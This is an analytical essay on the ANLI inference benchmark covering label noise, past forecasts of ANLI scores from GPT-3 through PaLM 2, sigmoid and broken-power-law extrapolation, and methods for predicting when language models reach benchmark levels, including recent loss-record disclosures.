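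The agreement also depends on using a fixed score as the threshold for having learned a task. When the threshold was half of each model's own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and at 80% it was 0.50. Liu and colleagues argue that this relative measure is misleading because a weak model can reach half of a very poor best score early. That seems right, but it means the shared order concerns when models become good at a task, not when they start improving. Those two points could be far apart on ANLI, where scores rise slowly.

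Chained tasks came after their parts, as expected, in 54 of 76 comparisons. In 19 the chained task came before one of its parts, and in three it came before both. A model can therefore sometimes pass a complex task without passing a simpler one that it seems to include, so inferring a learning order from ANLI's list of item types would be risky.

One chained task resembles a very easy ANLI item. A passage says that Nora gave three apples to Ben and Ben gave one to Li, and the model has to decide whether "Ben received apples first" follows. Models learned the simplest kind of coreference early in training, such as working out who "she" is in "Alice told Bob that she would be late". But coreference items in ANLI remained hard for finished models that had trained on ANLI's own training set. Coreference includes both easy and hard problems, so it is probably not a single skill that a model has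 or lacks.

### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth loss

Researchers may not need to choose the groups beforehand. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) derives them from the training curves. Its simplest method records the loss on each token throughout training and groups tokens whose loss curves have similar shapes.

This fails when one token depends on two skills, because its curve mixes both. They therefore split each token's loss by the direction in which the parameters moved. Between two checkpoints, the part of the change in loss due to a direction d is roughly

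(slope of the loss along d) × (distance the parameters moved along d),

plus a correction for curvature. They chose directions along which the loss curved most steeply, and grouped the tokens separately for each one.

The first test used a three-layer model that added three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the answer's digits by position but did not pick out the sums that required carrying a 1. In the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best group after the split by direction. About 36% of the groups formed after the split also showed a sudden change after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. None of the groups from the ordinary curves did.

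A second model, with 40 million parameters, was trained on Wikipedia. Some of its groups matched points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of these groups' curves changed suddenly while the ordinary loss stayed smooth.

Both models are far smaller than any that can do ANLI. For each direction they studied, Kangaslahti and colleagues also dropped every token whose loss rose along it, which removed about half of the tokens. This leaves out cases where a change helped some tokens and hurt others, which is the pattern that misleading cues would produce.

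A hidden breakthrough also needn't change an answer suddenly. The model's prediction depends on the sum over all directions, and that sum was often smooth even for a single group. On ANLI, a model could have many such breakthroughs while its accuracy, and even its margin on each type of item, rose gradually. These results make it more plausible that models learn in many small, abrupt changes, but they don't predict visible steps on ANLI.

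The simpler version of the method would be easy to try. Researchers could group the 1,200 round 3 development items by how their margins change over the OLMo 3 checkpoints, then compare the groups with the linguist's tags. A second training run could show whether the same items improve together again.

### Disputed labels and the highest possible score

Some items may never look learned because their labels are doubtful. In the 2022 version, Williams and colleagues report that the expert disagreed with the official label on about 2% to 3% of items in each round. Another 3% to 5% or so could reasonably have more than one label. For instance, whether a 2012 television film is seven years old "this year" depends on when someone wrote the hypothesis and on the month the film came out.

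If 3% of the labels are wrong and 5% of the items have two defensible answers, a perfect reader who matches the official answer on half of those ambiguous items would score about 94% or 95%. The best round averages in 2026 are below 80%, so doubtful labels can't account for most of the remaining errors.

The true share of doubtful items could be higher than one expert's estimate, because ANLI's selection favours them. Suppose each checker has a probability q of agreeing with the writer. With two checkers and a third to break ties,

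probability of passing = q² + 2q²(1 − q) = q²(3 − 2q).

A clear item with q = 0.9 passes 97% of the time, but a doubtful one with q = 0.6 still passes 65% of the time. The item also has to fool the model first. If the model answered like a typical reader, it would disagree with the writer on 40% of the doubtful items and only 10% of the clear ones. Over both stages, a doubtful item would be about 2.7 times as likely as a clear one to end up in the test.

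Better measurements of human disagreement exist only for other tests. ChaosNLI (*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, 2020) has 100 labels for each of about 4,600 items from SNLI, MNLI and αNLI. Models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the items where people agreed most to about 50% where they agreed least. According to *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), ChaosNLI items were deliberately selected for ambiguity, so the collection overstates how common such disagreement is.

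People disagree partly because the task leaves some details unspecified. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) attributes some of the disagreement in ChaosNLI to readers being unsure whether the two sentences were about the same thing, as in the earlier example of the sinking boats.

Disputed labels already affect the scores of strong models on MNLI. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the predictions that MNLI counts as errors by Llama 3.1 405B, and found some ambiguity in every one. In one case, 31 of 100 people had chosen the model's answer. If the same happens on ANLI, the doubtful items will look like a last skill group that no model learns. Collecting 100 labels for each of a few hundred ANLI items would identify the doubtful ones among them.

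## How forecasts of ANLI scores turned out

In 2020, anyone forecasting ANLI scores had results from eight GPT-3 models to work with, and only the largest had scored above chance. Two people published forecasts based on GPT-3's benchmark results that year, but neither forecast ANLI scores.

### Two forecasts that left ANLI out

*Predictions for GPT-N*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, sorts GPT-3's 63 benchmarks and sub-tests by how their scores changed with model size. The sorting relied on formal tests for a few curves and on visual judgement for the rest. Some scores seemed to rise in a straight line, and the post estimates the model size at which these would reach 100%. Others seemed to be levelling off. The post describes ANLI and RTE, the two-label inference test, as "stepped, unclear" and makes no forecast for either.

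That caution now looks more justified than one of the contributor's firmer predictions, which was that larger models would improve little on Word in Context. PaLM later scored above chance on that test.

Lukas Finnveden used a more careful method in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). The first step was to put every test on the same scale:

progress = (accuracy − chance) / (highest possible accuracy − chance).

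Finnveden then plotted progress against pretraining loss instead of model size. All eight GPT-3 models had trained on 300 billion tokens, more than the scaling laws of the time recommended for the small ones. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, and a trend based on size would have understated the benefit of scaling up. Finnveden used a published scaling law to convert each future loss into the parameters, text and compute needed to reach it.

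The method assumes that models with the same loss score about equally well on a test, whatever their size. Du and colleagues later found good evidence for this.

Finnveden fitted both straight lines and sigmoids, which are S-shaped curves that rise slowly at first, speed up and level off near the maximum. He left ANLI, arithmetic and unscrambling words out of the linear forecasts because their results clearly didn't follow straight lines. From the sigmoid forecasts he left out only ANLI, on which GPT-3 "just barely manages to start on an s-curve". He also warned that the midpoint of a sigmoid is hard to predict from noisy data without many points beyond the midpoint.

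Others doubted that scaling would be enough. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2020 that GPT-3's poor result suggested ANLI "may require radically new ideas".

### What one score above chance can predict

A worked example shows why leaving ANLI out was sensible. Suppose progress follows a logistic curve, the usual kind of sigmoid, in the logarithm of training compute:

progress = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = z₀ + k log₁₀(C/C₀).

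Here C₀ is GPT-3's compute, C is the new model's compute, and k is the slope, or how much z rises for each tenfold increase in compute. Progress is 0 at chance and 1 at 100% accuracy. GPT-3's 40.2% on round 3 is a progress of 0.10, which makes z₀ about −2.16. An accuracy of 60% is a progress of 0.4, or a z of −0.41. The compute needed to reach 60% is therefore

C/C₀ = 10^(1.76/k).

Everything depends on k, which a single point can't determine.

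| Slope k | Accuracy implied for GPT-3 13B (%) | Compute needed for 60%, relative to GPT-3 | Accuracy at 8 times GPT-3's compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.7 | 57 times | 48 |
| 2 | 34.1 | 8 times | 61 |
| 3 | 33.6 | 4 times | 76 |

The 13-billion-parameter model scored 34.5%, within one standard error of all three predictions. The six smaller models' scores don't distinguish between the three curves either, because every curve predicts scores within two points of chance for them. GPT-3's results were therefore equally compatible with needing 4 times or 57 times as much compute.

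Sampling error widens the range further. GPT-3's true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from 37.4% to 43.0%. With a slope of 1, that uncertainty alone means that reaching 60% could take from 24 to 210 times GPT-3's compute. The choice of ceiling matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 95%, to allow for disputed labels, raises the estimate from 57 to 64 times GPT-3's compute.

A first score above chance might not be the start of a rise. Wei and colleagues note that GPT-3, given solved examples, scored about 55% on the development set of Word in Context but did no better than chance on the test set. GPT-3's lead over chance on ANLI was firmer, but it appeared in only one round.

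### PaLM and PaLM 2

Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that the model scored 39.6% on round 2 when given several solved examples, compared with 34.0% for GPT-3.

Google's PaLM followed in April 2022. It had almost the same number of parameters as Megatron-Turing, 540 billion, but scored 48.7% on round 2 with one example, while Megatron-Turing scored 39.7%. A forecast based on parameter count would not have predicted that nine-point difference.

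PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, eight times as many as GPT-3. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) lists its score on round 3 as 52.3% with one example. The rise from GPT-3's 40.2% to 52.3% implies a slope of about 1.4 on the logistic curve, which nobody could have worked out from GPT-3's results alone. At that slope, reaching 60% would take about 19 times GPT-3's compute.

Even this slope is uncertain, because GPT-3 had 50 examples in its prompt and PaLM had one. With no examples, GPT-3 scored 34.5% and PaLM 45.7%, which implies a slope of 2.8. But 34.5% is so close to chance that any slope above about 1.4 would fit.

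Finnveden added PaLM to the graphs in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022). Google hadn't published PaLM's loss, so Finnveden estimated it from the model's size and training text. PaLM's average over all categories fell right on the sigmoid trend fitted to GPT-3, though individual categories landed above or below theirs. Finnveden called the gains on ANLI impressive but not too surprising for a roughly sigmoidal curve.

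That seems fair, but it is weak evidence for the sigmoid. According to the table above, any score from 48% to 76% would have fitted a logistic curve with a slope between 1 and 3. Finnveden had published no curve for ANLI in 2020, so PaLM's score couldn't have contradicted one. Finnveden also pointed out that training methods had probably improved in the two years since GPT-3. An average right on the trend might therefore mean that scale alone had raised scores slightly less than expected.

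PaLM's result is stronger evidence that ANLI didn't need a radically new approach, because the model gained about 12 points with the same basic design as GPT-3.

In a third post, Finnveden (2023) added PaLM 2 and GPT-4. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's scores on only four of the benchmarks, which didn't include ANLI. The largest PaLM 2 model scored 67.1% on round 3 when given one example. Finnveden's view of the trends was much the same as the year before.

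PaLM 2 provides a rough test of the slope of 1.4. According to a leak, the model had 340 billion parameters and trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which implies 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2.9 times PaLM's compute. For that much compute, the logistic curve predicts a score of about 62%, five points below PaLM 2's actual score.

Plotting against loss gives a different answer. By 2023 Finnveden had switched to the Chinchilla scaling law, under which models should train on more text than earlier laws recommended. It estimates the reducible loss, the part that more training or a larger model could remove, as

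reducible loss = 406.4 N^(−0.34) + 410.7 D^(−0.28),

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This gives about 0.31 for GPT-3, 0.23 for PaLM and 0.17 for PaLM 2. Finnveden adjusted the GPT-3 figures for less efficient training, so the first value is approximate. In proportion, the loss fell about as much from PaLM to PaLM 2 as from GPT-3 to PaLM. A logistic curve in the logarithm of this loss predicts about 72% for PaLM 2, five points too high.

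The two forecasts fit the same kind of curve to the same earlier scores, but they differ by ten points because PaLM 2's developers used their compute to train a model with fewer parameters on more text.

A model's average score on other tests can also be a poor guide to its ANLI score. Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, reached 99.5% of PaLM 2's performance on average across a set of language tests. It scored 56.8% on round 3 of ANLI, about ten points lower than PaLM 2.

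### A gain with almost no extra compute

Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, raised PaLM's ANLI score without making the model larger. They trained it on another 1.3 billion tokens from the same sources, which took 0.16% more compute, and made two changes to the usual next-token prediction. The model filled in missing passages for half of this training, and for the other half it continued a text after reading the opening with attention running in both directions.

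They did this to three checkpoints from PaLM's training run. The scores are percent accuracy with no examples in the prompt.

| Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 182 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 44.3 | 41.3 | 43.8 | 46.7 |
| 329 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 49.4 | 42.7 | 42.8 | 49.3 |
| 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 48.4 | 44.2 | 45.7 | 57.0 |

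The extra training raised the final model's round 3 score by 11.3 points. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1.4, a gain that large would normally take more than four times the compute.

Some of the gain may come from the model handling the prompt better. Adding one solved example to ordinary PaLM's prompt raised its score from 45.7% to 52.3%, more than half the gain from the extra training. Either way, a forecast based on compute alone would have missed the improvement.

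The table also shows ANLI scores within one training run, which are rarely available. From the first checkpoint to the last, PaLM's compute grew more than fourfold, but its round 3 score rose by only 1.9 points. A slope of 1.4 would have taken it from 43.8% to about 54%. Sampling error could account for a few points of the gap, and the learning rate was still falling at the earlier checkpoints. Still, a slope measured between finished models from different developers evidently can't be assumed to hold within a single run.

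PaLM already scored above chance at the first of these checkpoints, so the run doesn't show when it first did so. Three checkpoints are also too few to show separate steps.

### Whether past gains predict future ones

In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), Alyssa Vance found that models' recent improvement on a task was a poor predictor of their next improvement. Vance compared the scores of Google's three PaLM models, which had 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, on each task in BIG-Bench. The gain from the small model to the middle one explained only 4% of the variation in the gain from the middle one to the large one (R² = 0.04). Results were similar for a set of 30 other language tests and for comparisons using DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models.

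Several commenters blamed noise. Some of the tasks in MMLU, which Vance also used, have only about 100 questions, and the smaller models score near chance on many of them. One commenter added that using many tasks doesn't make up for having so few models, since a quirk of one model can affect many tasks at once.

Vance replied that noise should make the correlation negative, not zero. If the middle model gets lucky on a task, the first gain looks too large and the second too small. This did happen with the smallest Gopher models. Lasting differences between tasks would push the correlation the other way, but Vance thought the two effects were unlikely to cancel every time.

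The cancellation may be less of a coincidence than it sounds. Suppose each task has its own steady rate of improvement, which varies between tasks with variance τ², and each score has independent noise with variance σ². Then

correlation between gains = (τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²).

Noise alone gives a correlation of −0.5. The correlation is between −0.2 and 0.2 (an R² of at most 0.04) whenever τ² is between 0.5 and 1.75 times σ². This range is fairly wide, so Vance's data could easily contain real differences between tasks that don't show up.

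Another commenter offered an explanation that doesn't depend on noise. If each task's score follows an S-curve that begins at an unpredictable model size and rises quickly, few tasks will be improving in both intervals. Some will stay flat and then jump, while others will jump and then level off, so the first gain is a poor predictor of the second.

ANLI fits the first half of this pattern. Scores hardly changed from the smallest GPT-3 model to the 13-billion-parameter one, and those results didn't indicate when the rise would come. ANLI fits the second half less well. With a slope of 1.4, progress would go from 10% to 90% over about a 1,600-fold increase in compute. Neighbouring PaLM models differ in compute by a factor of only eight or nine, so the rise would span three or four of the intervals between them. Once ANLI scores have begun to climb, a recent gain should be a useful sign of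 further gains, provided the training methods stay similar.

### Broken power laws

A reader of Finnveden's third post objected that sigmoids extrapolate poorly, and recommended the broken power laws proposed in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022). A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A broken power law is several such lines joined by smooth bends, called breaks.

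For a test that starts at chance and can reach 100%, the version with one break is

1 − progress = (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−cf).

The left side is the fraction of the total improvement that remains. The break occurs at compute d, f sets how gradual the break is, and c sets how fast the remaining errors decrease after it.

If c times f equals 1, this is exactly the logistic curve from the worked example. In a logistic curve, how fast scores rise from chance also determines how fast they approach the maximum. A broken power law lets the two speeds differ, which seems more realistic, since the first ANLI items might be easy for a model to learn and the last ones very hard.

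The extra freedom greatly changes long-range forecasts. The next table compares the logistic curve with a broken power law that has a very sharp break. Both curves pass through GPT-3's score of 40.2% and PaLM's 52.3%.

| Curve | Compute for 60%, relative to GPT-3 | Compute for 80%, relative to GPT-3 | Prediction for PaLM 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 19 times | 160 times | 62 |
| Sharp break | 41 times | 24,000 times | 58 |

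PaLM 2's 67.1% is closer to the logistic prediction, though better training may have contributed to that score. A forecaster with only the first two scores could not have chosen between the curves.

Caballero and colleagues fitted their formula, a broken power law, and four simpler ones to results from smaller training sets, then used each to predict results for larger ones. Theirs was the most accurate on 15 of 20 language tasks, and the next best was the most accurate on two. One of the simpler formulas, which includes the logistic curve as a special case, was the most accurate on none. This is decent evidence for broken power laws, but only ten of the tasks used test scores. Those ten came from five BIG-Bench tests, each run with one and with two examples in the prompt, and the broken power law was the most accurate on seven. The other ten used prediction loss, which is usually easier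 to extrapolate.

Researchers still use sigmoids partly because they are simple. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on one scale of capability and difficulty and assumes that each score follows a sigmoid as capability rises.

Caballero and colleagues acknowledge limits to what their formula can predict. They trained small models to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 runs for each size of training set. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only if they included results from sets of at least 720. Even in a simulation with no noise, they needed results from sets of at least 415. A forecaster with only the seven smaller GPT-3 models had a harder task, because all seven still scored at chance on ANLI.

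In some of their examples, a single point beyond the break was enough for a forecast, because the earlier points helped to fix the shape of the curve. They also predicted the largest GPT-3 model's score on some tests from the seven smaller models. They say scores on many other tests vary so much between seeds that a forecast would need considerably more than seven model sizes. Finnveden also worried about noise and suggested fitting a power law only to scores more than about halfway from chance to the maximum. By 2023, PaLM 2 Large was the only one of these models past that point on round 3, at 51% of the way.

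A second break would be even harder to predict. Caballero and colleagues say that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the available data. If ANLI scores did rise in several steps, fitting a curve to the first step would not show when the next would occur.

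## Methods for predicting when a model will reach a benchmark level

A curve fitted to benchmark scores is of little use while those scores are flat. Forecasters can get more information from pretraining loss, continuous scores, fine-tuned copies of a model, or other developers' models. Some methods predict when a model will begin to score above chance, and others predict how high it will score after that. Predicting how high it will score is easier, and most accurate forecasts are of this kind.

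### From compute to loss to accuracy

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, so it is easier to predict than accuracy. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used it as an intermediate step. They first fitted the loss L of small models to

L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) C^−η,

where C is training compute, M is the number of training tokens per parameter, E is the lowest loss that more training could approach, and a, b and η are constants. They then fitted the average error rate on a set of tests to the loss:

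error = ε − k exp(−γL),

where ε, k and γ are also constants. To forecast a larger model's error rate, they used the first formula to predict its loss and put that loss into the second.

Six training runs of models with 11 million to 1.4 billion parameters were enough to predict a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error on 17 tests to within one percentage point. Training the larger model took about 20 times as much compute as the six runs together.

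The average score on the 17 tests is easier to predict than the scores on individual tests. If each test's forecast were off by about 4 points in unrelated directions, the average would be off by about 1 point. Gadre and colleagues acknowledge that individual tests can be difficult to predict.

They also chose tests on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored 10 points or more above chance. ANLI would almost certainly not have qualified, since even GPT-3 13B scored at chance on it. When every small model scores at chance, the scores can't determine k and γ. A forecaster could still predict a larger model's loss, but not its accuracy.

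The model-ladder method, named after the series of small models it starts from, makes a separate forecast for each test, using the loss on that test's answers instead of general pretraining loss. Its developers forecast scores on eight tests for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The forecasts were within 2 points on four tests. On the other four, where scores varied more between neighbouring checkpoints, the average error was 6.9 points, as large as GPT-3's lead over chance on round 3 of ANLI.

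### How often accuracy follows loss

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tests that Gadre and colleagues had run, including those left out of the average. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Scores on the other 28 got worse, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Gadre and colleagues chose tests on which small models already did well. Some of the other tests may also have been too hard for any of the models. The largest training runs by Gadre and colleagues used less than 10²² operations, about a tenth of what the 70-billion-parameter model had used when its ANLI score began to rise, so their models would probably have shown no trend on ANLI.

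The 39% figure depends partly on which models the researchers trained, so it isn't the probability that a new test will be predictable. For example, BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a second group of models, whose losses covered a narrow range. A trend was easier to see in the models trained by Gadre and colleagues, whose losses covered a wider range.

Other differences are harder to explain by range. Performance on CommonsenseQA improved smoothly in one group of models but changed direction in the other, although both groups were trained on the same web text dataset. The groups differed in model design and in the number of answer options in the test.

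The text used to measure loss matters too. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, than models trained on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. A forecaster who sets a loss threshold for ANLI should therefore keep the training text and the evaluation text fixed.

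### Measuring very low success rates

If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, an ordinary test will almost always record a zero. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured such low rates with a method called PassUntil. The model keeps generating answers to a problem until r of them are correct, where r is usually 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The researchers stopped after 100,000 attempts if the model had not succeeded.

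They expected the success rate P to depend on the number of parameters N as

P = exp(−cN^−α),

where c and α are constants. This curve can look like a jump even though it is smooth. With α = 0.5, a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would reach a success rate of about 2.6% with ten times as many parameters, and 32% with a hundred times as many.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different text. They fitted a curve to each problem using models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and used loss on the correct answer to help with the hardest problems. Then they predicted the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion parameters.

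| Test | Actual success rate (%) | Predicted (%) | Relative error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.990 | 5.987 | 0.05 |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279 | 4.402 | 2.9 |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.346 | 0.352 | 1.7 |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.261 | 0.311 | 19 |

The 0.05% error is the smallest of the four, and probably partly luck. The extrapolation was also short. The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest took only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest.

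The formula doesn't fit five of eight tasks that required learning an unusual pattern from examples, because success rates on them accelerated more than it allows. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may have several methods for solving a problem, and that a method useless in small models can improve faster than the others and take over. A forecast based on the method small models rely on would then be too low. Hu and colleagues call their test of this explanation superficial.

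PassUntil doesn't apply directly to ANLI, because the method requires tasks where guessing almost never succeeds. Generating thousands of answers would add little, since the evaluator can read the probabilities of all three labels directly. The closest equivalent is to track the margins after correcting for answers the model favours.

### Fine-tuning to bring the onset forward

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* presents a method for models that still score at chance. Fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes it rise above chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so earlier in training. This happens earlier still with more examples. A forecaster can measure the shift for several amounts of data, then extrapolate to predict when the model will rise above chance with only the few examples that fit in a prompt.

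The researchers fine-tuned many checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on random subsets of each task's data. They fitted the scores to

score = B + A × max(E(D) − L, 0), with E(D) = k(log D)^α + C,

where L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the loss at which the score leaves its floor, B. The other letters are constants. Setting D to the number of examples in the prompt gives the predicted onset without fine-tuning.

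They tested the method on MMLU, CommonsenseQA, grade-school maths problems and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. They found the true onsets using models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true onsets (nats are the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). They also measured how far ahead the method could predict by leaving out the later checkpoints. For MMLU and the maths problems, it worked with models that had used about a quarter of the compute needed for the onset, but for the other two tests it needed models that had used about half.

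An error of 0.1 nats in predicted loss corresponds to a large error in training tokens. The 70-billion-parameter model started improving on ANLI after 250 billion tokens. By a rough estimate from the Chinchilla scaling law described earlier, it would have reached a loss 0.1 nats higher at about 80 billion tokens and one 0.1 nats lower at about 1.4 trillion. Many of the errors in the study were much smaller than 0.1 nats, and a forecast for ANLI needs errors that small to be useful.

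The researchers also forecast performance on APPS, a difficult programming test on which every Llama 2 model scored close to zero. They predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of about 250 to 500 billion. No Llama 2 model was that large, so they could not check the forecast.

ANLI has about 163,000 training items, more than enough for this method. But a fine-tuned model could score above chance by learning clues in the hypotheses, as the RoBERTa model did when its premises were hidden. The forecaster should fine-tune a second set of copies on hypotheses alone, and date the onset from when the copies trained on both premises and hypotheses start to score higher.

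### Fitting easy and hard items separately

The U-shaped pattern that Wu and Lo found on MMLU also gives a way to forecast a jump. If scores on hard items are falling while scores on easy ones rise, each group shows a trend that the flat total does not.

Wu and Lo's method, Slice-and-Sandwich, sorts the items into three groups by difficulty, using only models below the jump. It fits one polynomial in the logarithm of compute to a continuous score for the easiest group, and another for the hardest. It then extends both curves and averages them to forecast the score on the whole test, and converts this forecast to accuracy using the relationship between that score and accuracy in the smaller models. Wu and Lo report that the method captured the rise well on MMLU, arithmetic and a set of questions in Persian.

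However, they chose the jump's position by looking at the full accuracy curve, then used every model below the jump to make the forecast. A real forecaster would not know how close the latest model was to the jump.

Polynomials are also sensitive to small errors. Suppose the hard group scores −0.60, −0.70 and −0.75 at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations. A quadratic through these points reaches its lowest value at about 3 × 10²³ operations and then rises. If the last score were −0.77, the lowest point would come at about 7 × 10²⁴, more than 20 times as many operations. Wu and Lo had 56 models in total, which reduces this problem, but there are far fewer comparable ANLI results.

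### The best scores at each level of compute

A developer may care more about the best score a given amount of compute can achieve than about the average model's score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best achievable score from about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones. Most of the models evaluated had received further training after pretraining.

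For each of six tests, researchers fitted a sigmoid in the logarithm of pretraining compute so that about 98% of models scored below it. They call this curve a capability boundary. At 10²⁴ operations, for example, the boundary was 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a maths test.

To see whether the boundaries lasted, the researchers fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next, usually about three months later. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. This check barely penalizes boundaries that are too high, because even one set far too high would cover 100% of models and miss the target by only 2 points. A second measure, which does penalize such boundaries, was stable on the same four tests.

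For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on MATH kept rising, from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Better training methods can therefore make a forecast based on compute badly out of date, at least for some kinds of reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues tested the boundaries only at levels of compute that earlier models had already covered. Their results therefore show how well a boundary holds over time, but not whether it can predict the first model to score above chance.

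ANLI was not among the six tests, and there are too few ANLI results to add it now. Estimating a 98th percentile directly takes at least 50 models at similar levels of compute. The boundary would also start above chance, since about 2% of models guessing at random on round 3 would score above 36.1%.

### Loss records from OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers rarely publish the losses of their strongest models, so outsiders have had to estimate them, as Finnveden did for PaLM. In the November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki released OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

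The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's codebase, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the losses. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct next token. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (40%), and a model at about 0.76 (47%) started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further major capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70.

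*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The faster rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. If so, part of the recent fall is catching up. This is hard to check because the record includes dates but not compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wants to see the same chart plotted against training operations.

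The measurements may also be unreliable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the unseen text sample is small and that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. If each new token covered 10% more text, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a 10% higher loss per token. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become 1.00, eliminating its lead over GPT-3.5.

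The record of ANLI scores starts too late to show when they began to rise. Its first model is GPT-3.5, which Microsoft measured at 58.1%. Loss on code may also be a poor predictor of scores on ANLI, which tests English prose, given Lourie and colleagues' findings on CoQA.

Anthropic published its loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards for good answers teach models to solve problems and write code.

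Training after pretraining can make a large difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Kaplan's main concern is the drawbacks of using loss to limit AI development. In Lorica's summary of the argument, developers held to such a limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning or use the time to find better training methods. Either would also make benchmark forecasts based on loss less reliable.

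In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models with public weights and equally good pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best models overall (range 35% to 75%). Over time, models can therefore reach a given benchmark score at a higher loss. Ivanov says the figure may not apply to the leading companies' private models.

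### Loss thresholds when loss falls faster

If a developer's model has a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's scale and a forecaster thinks some benchmark level requires 0.70, the date the developer reaches that level depends mostly on which rate of progress continues.

| Assumed fall in loss per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Effect of a 0.02 error in the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022, the rate before February 2026 | 2.7 years | 11 months |
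| 0.06, roughly the average since GPT-3.5 | 1 year | 4 months |
| 0.156, the rate since February 2026 | 5 months | 7 weeks |

When loss falls quickly, a small error in the threshold changes the predicted date only slightly. But the three rates give dates ranging from five months to almost three years away, so publishing only one would hide most of the uncertainty.

A forecast of the compute needed to reach 0.70 depends on why loss is falling faster. If developers are simply using more compute, they will reach 0.70 sooner but need the same amount, whereas better training methods would also reduce the amount needed.

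The threshold might also shift, because in the slowest case, almost three years of improvements in reinforcement learning could let a finished model reach the benchmark level before its pretraining loss fell to 0.70. Faster pretraining progress also does not necessarily mean faster benchmark progress. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note about why loss broke its earlier trend while two broad capability indices did not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from producing longer outputs.

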